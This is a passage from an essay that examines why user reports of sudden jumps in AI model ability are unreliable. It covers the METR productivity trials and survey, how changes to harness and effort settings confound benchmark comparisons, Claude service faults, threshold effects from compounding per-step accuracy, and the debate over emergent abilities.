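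In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with real language models. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, each person saw a page that introduced a model by name, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of the participants, a stronger model for another third, and a weaker model for the rest. Someone could therefore work with GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

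Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before they began, those who expected a stronger model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but remained after all three tasks. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not its name. Frequent chatbot users were no less susceptible to the label than others.

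Morabito and colleagues also examined what made people change their opinion of a model. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change, as did how confident they had come to feel about doing the tasks with it. The quality of the work they had produced with it did not predict the change.

After using the model, people lowered their rating if they had expected too much and raised it if they had expected too little. In release week, heavy publicity can therefore raise a model's overall rating and still leave its users disappointed, while a model released quietly may get lower ratings but more reports of a surprising jump. The reception of GPT-5 in 2025 would fit this pattern, since many people saw the model as a flop although it was roughly on the existing trend. Expectations aren't the only possible explanation, though, and nobody ran a controlled test of that release.

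The experiment covers one session and three tasks on which a weak model can produce something passable. A programmer whose tests keep failing gets clearer feedback than someone judging an acronym, and a first impression that lasts an hour may fade over months of work. Morabito and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they extend the warning to the preference data behind public leaderboards. LMArena, the leaderboard where they got their reasoning and creativity scores, normally hides the models' names until people have voted. Hiding the names is a good remedy for this problem, but few programmers can arrange it for their own work.

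### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR that compared developers' opinions of how AI affected their speed with the measured time they spent on tasks. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large public software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

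Before the study, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

Surprisingly, months of experience barely changed the developers' minds. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes a repair with AI in two hours can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, ranging from minutes to hours, so even a careful one would have had trouble spotting in his own results the 19% difference that the study found with random assignment and 246 tasks.

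The measured times were also self-reported. The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and METR compared the averages. Their mistake was therefore in their overall impression rather than in the individual times, and an overall impression is also what people usually give when they post about a new model. A log of start and finish times would have been a better source than memory, but a log can't show what the AI contributed unless it includes comparable tasks done without AI.

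People may also mistake ease for speed. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot didn't necessarily shorten tasks, but participants preferred to use it because it gave them a good starting point. It is reasonable to prefer a tool that makes work less tiring, but that preference doesn't show that the tool saves time.

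METR's result is now dated, since the developers worked between February and June 2025, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study setting that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed. They warned that AI could be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up these same developers. The trial is still the clearest demonstration that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

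### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, the developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly selected which ones they could do with AI. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by 18% among the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new developers, it reduced task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

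The estimates for the returning developers went from a loss of time with AI to a gain within a year, which is the kind of change people mean when they say that something "works now". But both of the new intervals include no effect, and the one for the returning developers overlaps slightly with the interval from the first trial, which ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. The averages also cover the whole later experiment, so they can't show whether any improvement came in November or at some other time.

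METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the tasks AI helped with most were the most likely to be missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk hours of manual work.

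Even a modest number of missing tasks could make the experiment greatly underestimate the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 90% on the ones they hold back, as in the two-hour example. If the withheld tasks would take up a fifth of their working time without AI, the overall saving is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 26%, but the experiment would show only 10%.

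*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to estimate that AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The developers therefore seem to have partly predicted where AI would help, although TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the difference larger.

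TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the highest gains in the sample, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This may be too high, because METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, or too low, because the missing tasks may have had much larger gains than any that the developers submitted. Data on the submitted tasks can't show how much time AI saved on the missing ones.

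Other problems made the results hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, including how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they had AI, so the times weren't always for equally good work. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. It judged that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, based partly on conversations with them.

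The refusals are also evidence, and better evidence than survey answers, because the developers gave up paid work rather than do without AI. One of them compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But the first trial showed that people can believe a tool is saving them time when it isn't. A refusal shows how much someone wants the tool, but not whether the reason is speed, comfort or a mistaken belief about speed.

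### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

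The two answers can differ even if everyone reports accurately. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 39 hours on her main analysis, where it doesn't help, and one hour on an interactive chart that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 59 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she is about 1.5 times as fast. But without AI, she would have skipped the chart and spent all 40 hours on the analysis. If the chart is worth no more than an hour of that analysis, AI hasn't made her week more valuable.

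People tend to do more of whatever has become quicker to do, so asking about speed will usually give a higher figure than asking about value. A speed figure can occasionally understate the gain in value, because AI sometimes makes valuable work possible that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Many reports of jumps are about speed. Karpathy estimated that the video dashboard an agent built for him in half an hour would once have taken a weekend. This is evidence of what the agent could do, but not of whether he would have spent a weekend on the dashboard.

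METR asked about value in three ways. One was how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another was what fraction of the value would have remained without it. Someone who answers two months for one month's work should also answer about a half to the second question, but the typical answers to the two questions differed noticeably. A person who gives a precise multiple for a new model's benefit may have had no better way to answer.

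METR also examined the claims of the seven people who had reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions, and confirmed none of them. It inspected the public work of two people and was confident that they had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of the agents' abilities. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two had given too little information to judge.

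METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that knowing about the earlier trial made them more realistic. It could also have made them too cautious, or their work may offer fewer opportunities for AI. If knowing about the trial did change their answers, expectations affect reports of small gains as well as large ones, so both need checking.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and those who did tended to report higher gains. The survey is therefore better evidence of what keen users believed in early 2026 than of how much AI helped technical workers in general.

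### What self-reports can establish

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment by Peng and others, summarised by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, developers had to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot were 55.8% faster than those without, and the participants underestimated the gain. The task was unusually favourable to AI because, as Becker and colleagues point out, the model's training data probably included plenty of similar code. Perhaps people tend to guess a moderate gain whatever the real one is, which would be too high when there is no gain and too low when it is large. Two experiments on such different tasks can't settle that, but they do show that it would be wrong to correct every self-report downwards by a fixed amount.

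The wider research suggests, but does not prove, that people overestimate their gains from AI. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found that results based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective or statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, typically about five per study, so the two kinds of result often concern different things. METR also notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. Part of the difference between surveys and experiments may therefore be real progress.

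If a person's bias stayed the same, it would cancel out of a comparison between two dates. Write the reported gain in speed as the true gain multiplied by a bias factor b. The growth in reported gains is then

(reported gain later) / (reported gain earlier) = (b later / b earlier) × (true gain later / true gain earlier)

If the ratio of reported to true gains (b) is constant, reported gains grow at the same rate as true gains, however inflated each report is. In METR's first trial, developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so b was about 1.5. Dividing by the same factor would reduce the median gain reported in the 2026 survey from threefold to twofold.

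There is little reason to think b stays constant, especially around a release. It can rise with excitement and fall with disappointment. If b rises from 1.2 to 1.5 while the true gain doesn't change, reported gains go up by 25%. People who post about a new model in its first week are doing so when their bias is most likely to have changed.

The trend in METR's survey has this problem too. The median respondent put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three figures in a single sitting, so the first is a recollection that hindsight could have distorted. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would allow it to measure the trend from answers given at the time and check the forecast.

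Self-reports are most reliable about things the person could observe directly. A programmer knows that an agent finished a particular job, that the tests passed, and that the previous model failed on the same job last month. If both attempts are on record, the report is good evidence that the new system can do something the old one failed to do, at least on that occasion. Dated reports from many people answering the same question can also show that opinion has shifted and roughly when. The size of a gain is much harder to observe, because it depends on how the work would have gone without the new system. The cause is also much harder to observe, since tools and settings often change along with the model.

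Survey answers might improve if they had consequences. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep access to AI tools, but nobody had to pay. For a future survey, METR suggests taking away some respondents' access for a month, with a known probability, so that people have a reason to work out what the tools are worth to them before they answer.

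## What else changes when a model changes

When someone reports that "the new model can do it", usually more than the model has changed since the last attempt. The harness has been updated, the default effort level may be different, the person has had months of practice, and the project is further along. Any of these could turn a failure into a success even with the old model. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that several possible causes changed together, so the result can't show which one was responsible.

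AI companies often change several things at once. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) that it adjusts the harness before each release to suit the new model. Most people who used Claude Code on its default settings moved to Claude Opus 5.5 the day it came out, 22 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). They could have had a new model, a retuned harness and a new default effort level without choosing any of them.

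### Harness and effort level

Changing only the harness can make a model seem much more or less capable. Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists scores from February 2026 on a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, solved 9% of the tasks in Claude Code and 49.4% in another harness, Terminus 2. The gap suggests that Kimi and Claude Code were a poor match, but a user who switched to Terminus 2 would have seen the model go from failing nearly every task to solving about half. MiniMax M2.1 did better in Claude Code (42.7%) than in Terminus 2 (32.6%), so neither harness is best for every model.

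Different test conditions can even reverse a ranking. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for a later version of the benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 84.3%. Another R&D World table (2026) takes its Claude scores from Anthropic and its GPT-5.5 score from OpenAI's launch of that model. In that table, Mythos 5 leads by 88.0% to 83.4%.

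A model's effort setting also affects its results. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, Opus 5 completes 36.9% at "high" effort and 44.3% at "max", according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. Higher effort can also annoy users. In an example from The Decoder, Opus 5 fixed a bug at its lowest setting by changing one character, while at "xhigh" it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

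Users don't always know that the effort has changed. gmagazine reports that Opus 4.8 answered programmers' requests without a thinking stage unless they asked for one, whereas Opus 5 thinks by default. A developer who replaced only the model's name in a program would also have switched on thinking. Epoch AI notes that some coding agents adjust the effort themselves, in ways that neither users nor testers can see or correct.

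Extra computation can also mean extra attempts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it announced that the model had beaten the best human score on an engineering exam. The Decoder pointed out that, according to a footnote, the model did so only by exploring several solutions in parallel and picking the best. Without this, it tied with the best human.

### Two models in two harnesses

A programmer who switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code to Opus 4.5 in Terminus 2 would have tried only two of the four possible combinations of model and agent. Wizwand has scores for all four.

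| | Old harness (Claude Code) | New harness (Terminus 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (Sonnet 4.5) | 41.6%, the programmer's old experience | 51.7%, never tried |
| New model (Opus 4.5) | 53.9%, never tried | 57.3%, the programmer's new experience |

Someone who compares only the top left cell with the bottom right, as in the anecdote, would credit Opus 4.5 with the whole rise of 15.7 points. But changing only the harness raises the score by 10.1 points, and changing only the model raises it by 12.3. These add up to more than 15.7 because the better harness raised the weaker model's score more than the stronger model's. The model's contribution is therefore 12.3 points (78% of the rise) if the model changes first and 5.6 points (36%) if the harness changes first. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so 5.6 points is a difference of five tasks and could be luck.

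When Willison's preview of Opus 4.5 expired during a weekend of work on sqlite-utils, he carried on with Sonnet 4.5, so he could compare the two cells on the left. Few anecdotes include even that comparison. If the effort level, prompt, user's skill, task, project, provider's service, harness and model can each be old or new, there are 256 combinations, and the usual anecdote compares only two of them.

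Companies usually keep selling an older model for some time after its successor appears, so it is often easy to rerun the task with the old model in the current harness, using the same prompt and starting files. If the old model succeeds, the new one wasn't necessary for the task. If it fails several times where the new model succeeds, the case for a real improvement is much stronger. The old model may be at a slight disadvantage, though, if the company has tuned the current harness for the new one.

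### Prompts, tasks and projects

Users get better at working with models. A programmer who has learned to divide a large job, specify the tests that must pass and stop an agent that has gone off track will get better results from any model. In a December 2025 post, Karpathy blamed himself for not having mastered the past year's tools, which suggests that some of his improvement may have come from learning to use them.

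Users may also give the new model better instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* recommends changes to prompts and harnesses for particular problems, such as an unattended agent that stops partway through a long job. Someone who follows this advice and then compares the results with last month's has changed both the instructions and the model. The effect may be small in this case, since Anthropic expects prompts written for Opus 5 to work well unchanged.

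People often change the task when they change models. They may have tried the old model on a complicated program at work and then, when the new one came out, asked it for a small game. Either model could probably have made the game.

The same request can become a different task after a few months. Someone may since have written tests that let the agent check its own work, recorded why the first attempt failed, or fixed a fault in a library the program depends on. Any of these would make a second attempt easier, whichever model makes it. A project can also become harder to work on as it grows, so a model that built the first version quickly may seem to have got worse later. Programmers normally keep old versions of their code, so they can rule out these effects by repeating the request on the version where the first attempt failed.

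### The Opus 5.5 launch table

Companies can control these differences, but they don't always explain how they did it. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a table that compared it with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks. In *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), Andreas Maier objected that Anthropic said it had tested at maximum effort but didn't state the level used for the Opus 5 column. The statement may cover both columns, but if it doesn't, as Maier points out, the table compares two configurations and describes only one.

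Maier was most struck by Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks from scientists' own research, where the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%. He argued that either a half-step release had doubled the system's ability at this work, or Anthropic had tested Opus 5 under conditions that didn't suit it.

Other published results rule out the second explanation for this benchmark. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 30.0% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%, plus or minus about three points, both in Claude Code at maximum effort. The Terminal-Bench team published the 30.0% figure before Opus 5.5 came out. One of Terminal-Bench's leaders also works at Anthropic, but the gap with equal settings is slightly larger than the one Anthropic advertised.

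Part of the gap may come from how the team chose the tasks. It accepted only 70 of 920 proposals, rejected tasks that the best current systems already solved easily, and calibrated the set against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If reviewers had thrown out every task that Opus 5 could do, Opus 5 would have scored zero, and a different model of equal ability would have appeared to make a huge jump. The real selection was much milder, and it can't have raised every newer model's score to 60%, since Claude Fable 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, scored 40%. Opus 5.5 made a large advance on this kind of work, though "doubled" may overstate it.

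Maier's objection matters more when the gap between scores is small. Anthropic reported a rise from 74.0% to 81.8% between the two models on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Under Snorkel AI's stricter scoring, moving Opus 5 from "high" to "max" effort raises its score by 7.4 points, almost as much as that 7.8-point rise. If Anthropic had run Opus 5 at "high", effort might therefore explain most of the rise. There is no evidence that it did, and Maier does not accuse the company of anything.

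Anthropic warns that the same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, so matching the setting doesn't settle what a fair comparison is. In tests reported by Digital Matters, Opus 5.5 at "max" used about 119,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task, against 73,000 for Opus 5. Testers could instead give both models the same number of tokens or the same budget, but each choice would answer a different question.

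Most users won't see the advertised gap, because the default effort level is "medium" on Opus 5.5 and was "high" on Opus 5. Anthropic found that the new model at "medium" matched or beat the old one at "high" on coding and office work. A person who keeps the defaults may report that little has changed except the speed and the bill, while someone who raises the effort to "max" may report a jump.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also includes anecdotes. One tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, which Anthropic thinks would have taken a team of engineers weeks. That is impressive evidence of what Opus 5.5 can do, but nobody reports giving Opus 5 the same job. A better example is a slow-loading web app that both models tried to fix. Opus 5.5 sped it up in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how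 the app behaved.

### Scores from four launches

Comparing tables from different companies is even riskier. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score, 75.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (74.1%), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (73.7%) and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (67.4%). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Benjamin Marie, 2026) showed that the companies had tested under different and only partly disclosed conditions, so the scores are not a reliable ranking.

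Marie found much larger discrepancies on other benchmarks. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. Anthropic later reported 40.0% for Opus 5.5. A reader who compared that with Meta's score for Opus 5 would conclude that the newer model was about ten points worse, although Anthropic's own scores show a 13-point improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta's score for Opus 5 was lower than Anthropic's, at 68.3% compared with 75.4%.

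Companies also copy one another's scores. Marie traced several of the scores that OpenAI gave for competing models to Anthropic's and Google's publications. He sees nothing wrong with this if the test conditions match. But a company may run its own new model in the latest harness at the highest effort and take its rivals' scores from older or weaker set-ups. The difference in testing can then look like a jump in capability.

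### When users said Claude had got worse

A provider can also change the service while the model keeps its name. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system pick poorer answers more often.

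One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, according to Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). In the worst hour, it affected 16% of these requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The faults affected some users more than others. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account, explains that the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. If 16% of requests had been misrouted independently, 83% of people making ten requests would have had at least one bad answer. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of people would have had ten bad answers and everyone else none. Users who insisted that Claude was broken and users who thought the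 others were imagining it could therefore both have been describing their own experience accurately.

An ordinary benchmark could easily have missed this. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of the tasks, and a faulty server cuts that to 45%. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall score falls only to 57.6%, and if it affects 1%, the drop is far too small to notice. Many benchmark scores also date from a model's release, so a score from May can't reveal a fault that began in August. The complaints were easier to check when they described something that should never happen, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. One saved example of that is good evidence of a fault, whereas a complaint that "Claude seems stupid today" could be the result of an unlucky run.

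Something similar happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, had at first pointed to a lower default effort level and to "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to think. Nine days later Anthropic published a fuller explanation with three causes.

| Dates in 2026 | Change in Claude Code | Effect |
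|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from "high" to "medium" | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's pause, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A standing instruction told the model to write much less | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations |

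Anthropic had tested all three changes. It knew that "medium" effort gave slightly worse results but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a benchmark that starts each task afresh would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's engineers, some of whom were using a different version of Claude Code than the public. The writing limit passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set. Testers who sent requests straight to the model, without Claude Code, would have found nothing wrong, because none of the changes affected those requests.

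Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples. These users had an advantage over people who praise a new release, because the model's name hadn't changed and nobody had told them to expect a difference. Even so, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The findings don't confirm every complaint. A tester would need roughly 4,400 attempts before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a fall in success from 50% to 47%, so a single user is unlikely to have noticed a drop that small in four days.

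Both episodes make it harder to trust that a familiar model is still running in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic said "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Six months later it lowered the default effort level to shorten waiting times, and told users in a notice within Claude Code. The two statements are compatible because the model itself was the same, but people who kept the default still got worse results. Such changes are also difficult to check from outside, since Claude Code has by default left the model's raw reasoning out of the transcripts saved on users' computers since February, as Maier notes.

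Repairs like these can create a false jump. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at the end of March was running it at "medium" effort and, in some sessions, with the memory bug. By the end of April, the same person might have been using Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort by default, without the bug. Opus 4.7 would have seemed much better even if the model itself had not improved. But anyone who tried it in its first four days used it with a writing limit that hurt its performance. Going back to Opus 4.6 wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the limit applied to both models.

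During the investigation, Anthropic also compared the two models under better-controlled conditions. It had each model use the same review tool to review the code changes that had introduced the memory bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The harness, the task and the state of the project can't explain this difference. But Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran the test, and one bug can't show how much better Opus 4.7 is at reviewing code.

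## How steady progress can make a task start working suddenly

Even when only the model has changed, a task can start working overnight without an unusual leap in the model's ability. A long task needs many things to go right, and a small improvement in each can turn almost certain failure into likely success. The user adds a second threshold by deciding what success rate is high enough to be worth the trouble.

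### A task with a hundred steps

Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task is then

p × p × … × p = p^n

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Few people would notice this gain on a test of single steps, where it is only 1.5 percentage points, although the model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

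The table follows an imaginary series of models in which every release halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Release | Mistakes per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 43% | 0.02% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 66% | 2% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 82% | 13% | practically 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
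| 6 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

Someone with 10-step tasks would say the models have long been useful and keep getting slightly better. Someone with 100-step tasks would call the first two releases useless and report a breakthrough around the fourth or fifth. Someone with 1,000-step tasks would still find the fifth inadequate. All three would be right, even though every release made the same relative improvement.

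Halving the mistakes raises the success rate to roughly its square root, so 37% becomes about 61%. A single halving can therefore add at most about 25 percentage points, which happens when the success rate rises from 25% to 50%. If a release takes a task from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, on these assumptions it has cut the mistakes by much more than half.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest task that a model completes at a given success rate s, which is ln s / ln p steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 steps at 99.5%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the same progress can look modest when measured by error rate and explosive when measured by task length. The error rate per step can't fall below zero, but task length has no upper limit and grows exponentially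 if the error rate shrinks by a constant factor each year. METR's time horizon measures task length, so it can rise smoothly for years while one task after another abruptly starts to work.

### When delegating starts to pay

A model doesn't have to be reliable to be worth using, as long as it saves time on average. Suppose a job takes T hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the job by hand after all. With a success rate of s, delegating takes c + (1 − s)T hours on average, which is less than T when

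s > c/T

If a job takes a person four hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes two, delegating the job saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than 50% of the time. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time wastes an average of 12 minutes per job, and one that succeeds 55% of the time saves 12 minutes. If the job has 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 99.2% to 99.4% raises the success rate for the whole job from about 45% to about 55%.

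A sensible programmer would do every such job by hand before that rise and delegate every one after it. Someone whose jobs are mostly alike could so hand over most of the work within weeks, which may partly explain why Karpathy's balance between manual and agent coding reversed so quickly. The invisible line that Willison described in January could also be such a threshold. Crossing it changes the programmer's habits a lot, but at first saves only those 12 minutes per job.

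The threshold also differs between users. If a failed attempt does damage that takes D hours to repair, delegating saves time only when s > (c + D)/(T + D). With 20 hours of damage, the threshold for the same job rises from 50% to 92%. At a success rate of 78%, a programmer whose failed attempts do no damage would truthfully report that the agent now saves more than an hour per job, while one who faces 20 hours of repairs would truthfully report that it still isn't safe to use.

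A model can also suddenly become useful without changing, because checking its work gets faster. If the programmer writes automatic tests that cut briefing and checking from two hours to 24 minutes, the threshold falls to 10%, and even the model that succeeds 13% of the time becomes worth trying.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

The steps of a real task aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n only as a baseline, because the true figure can be well above or below it. One reason is that mistakes tend to cluster. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, when an agent's action departed from the expected course, the next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

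At the same accuracy per step, a model completes more tasks if its mistakes are concentrated in a few of them. In an extreme case, a model might misunderstand 2% of its tasks, get every step of those wrong, and make no mistakes on the others. Its accuracy per step would be 98%, as in the earlier example, but it would complete 98% of 100-step tasks instead of 13%.

Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it, for example when a test fails. In the same paper's model, a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected mistake, or beyond rescue. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 3% of clean steps, and an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each later step. If the agent never repairs anything, only 5% of its 100-step runs end clean. Halving the mistake rate raises that to 22%. If the rate stays at 3% but the agent has a 20% chance at each step of fixing an uncorrected mistake,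 53% of the runs end clean.

A model that has learned to check its work and fix its mistakes can start completing long tasks without becoming more accurate at single steps, and a test of single steps would miss the improvement. Error correction also makes the success rate on long tasks an unreliable guide to accuracy at each step. A model that completes 61% of 100-step tasks may be right 99.5% of the time at each step, or it may make mistakes fairly often and be good at correcting them.

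The threshold effect still holds, because a modest rise in the chance of repairing an error can turn a task that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. The effect is weaker when one step is hard and the rest are easy, because the whole task then succeeds about as often as the hard step does, however many steps there are.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a similar effect in the early 2020s, when comparing models of different sizes rather than successive releases. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

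The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. On an all-or-nothing test, a model adding two four-digit numbers gets no credit unless every digit of the answer is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting all n digits right is about p^n, so its score can seem to jump from near zero even when p rises smoothly with model size. They acknowledged that the digits aren't really independent, but found that the approximation matched the published curves.

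They then tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance. Users have the same trouble seeing early progress. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so someone who gives up after ten attempts will probably see no difference between it and a model that never succeeds.

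Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the option the model ranked highest was correct. This figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tests used those rules, so the rescored answers are better evidence.

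Later work found sudden changes that smoother scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their training on two multiple-choice exams. The models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, and then their scores improved. This happened even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any small amount.

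*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at all unless it has a minimum number of layers. This theoretical counterexample refutes the claim that every sudden ability is a mirage, but one artificial problem doesn't show how common real sudden abilities are. According to a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, and researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works inside.

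A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes how both sides can be right. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, only some of the copies may acquire an ability. The average over many copies then rises gradually with model size, even though each copy either has the ability or lacks it.

All-or-nothing scoring is often right for users, because one wrong character can stop an otherwise correct program from running. The word "mirage" fits a claim that something unusual happened inside the model, but not a user's report that a program finally runs.

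### Rising tides and crashing waves

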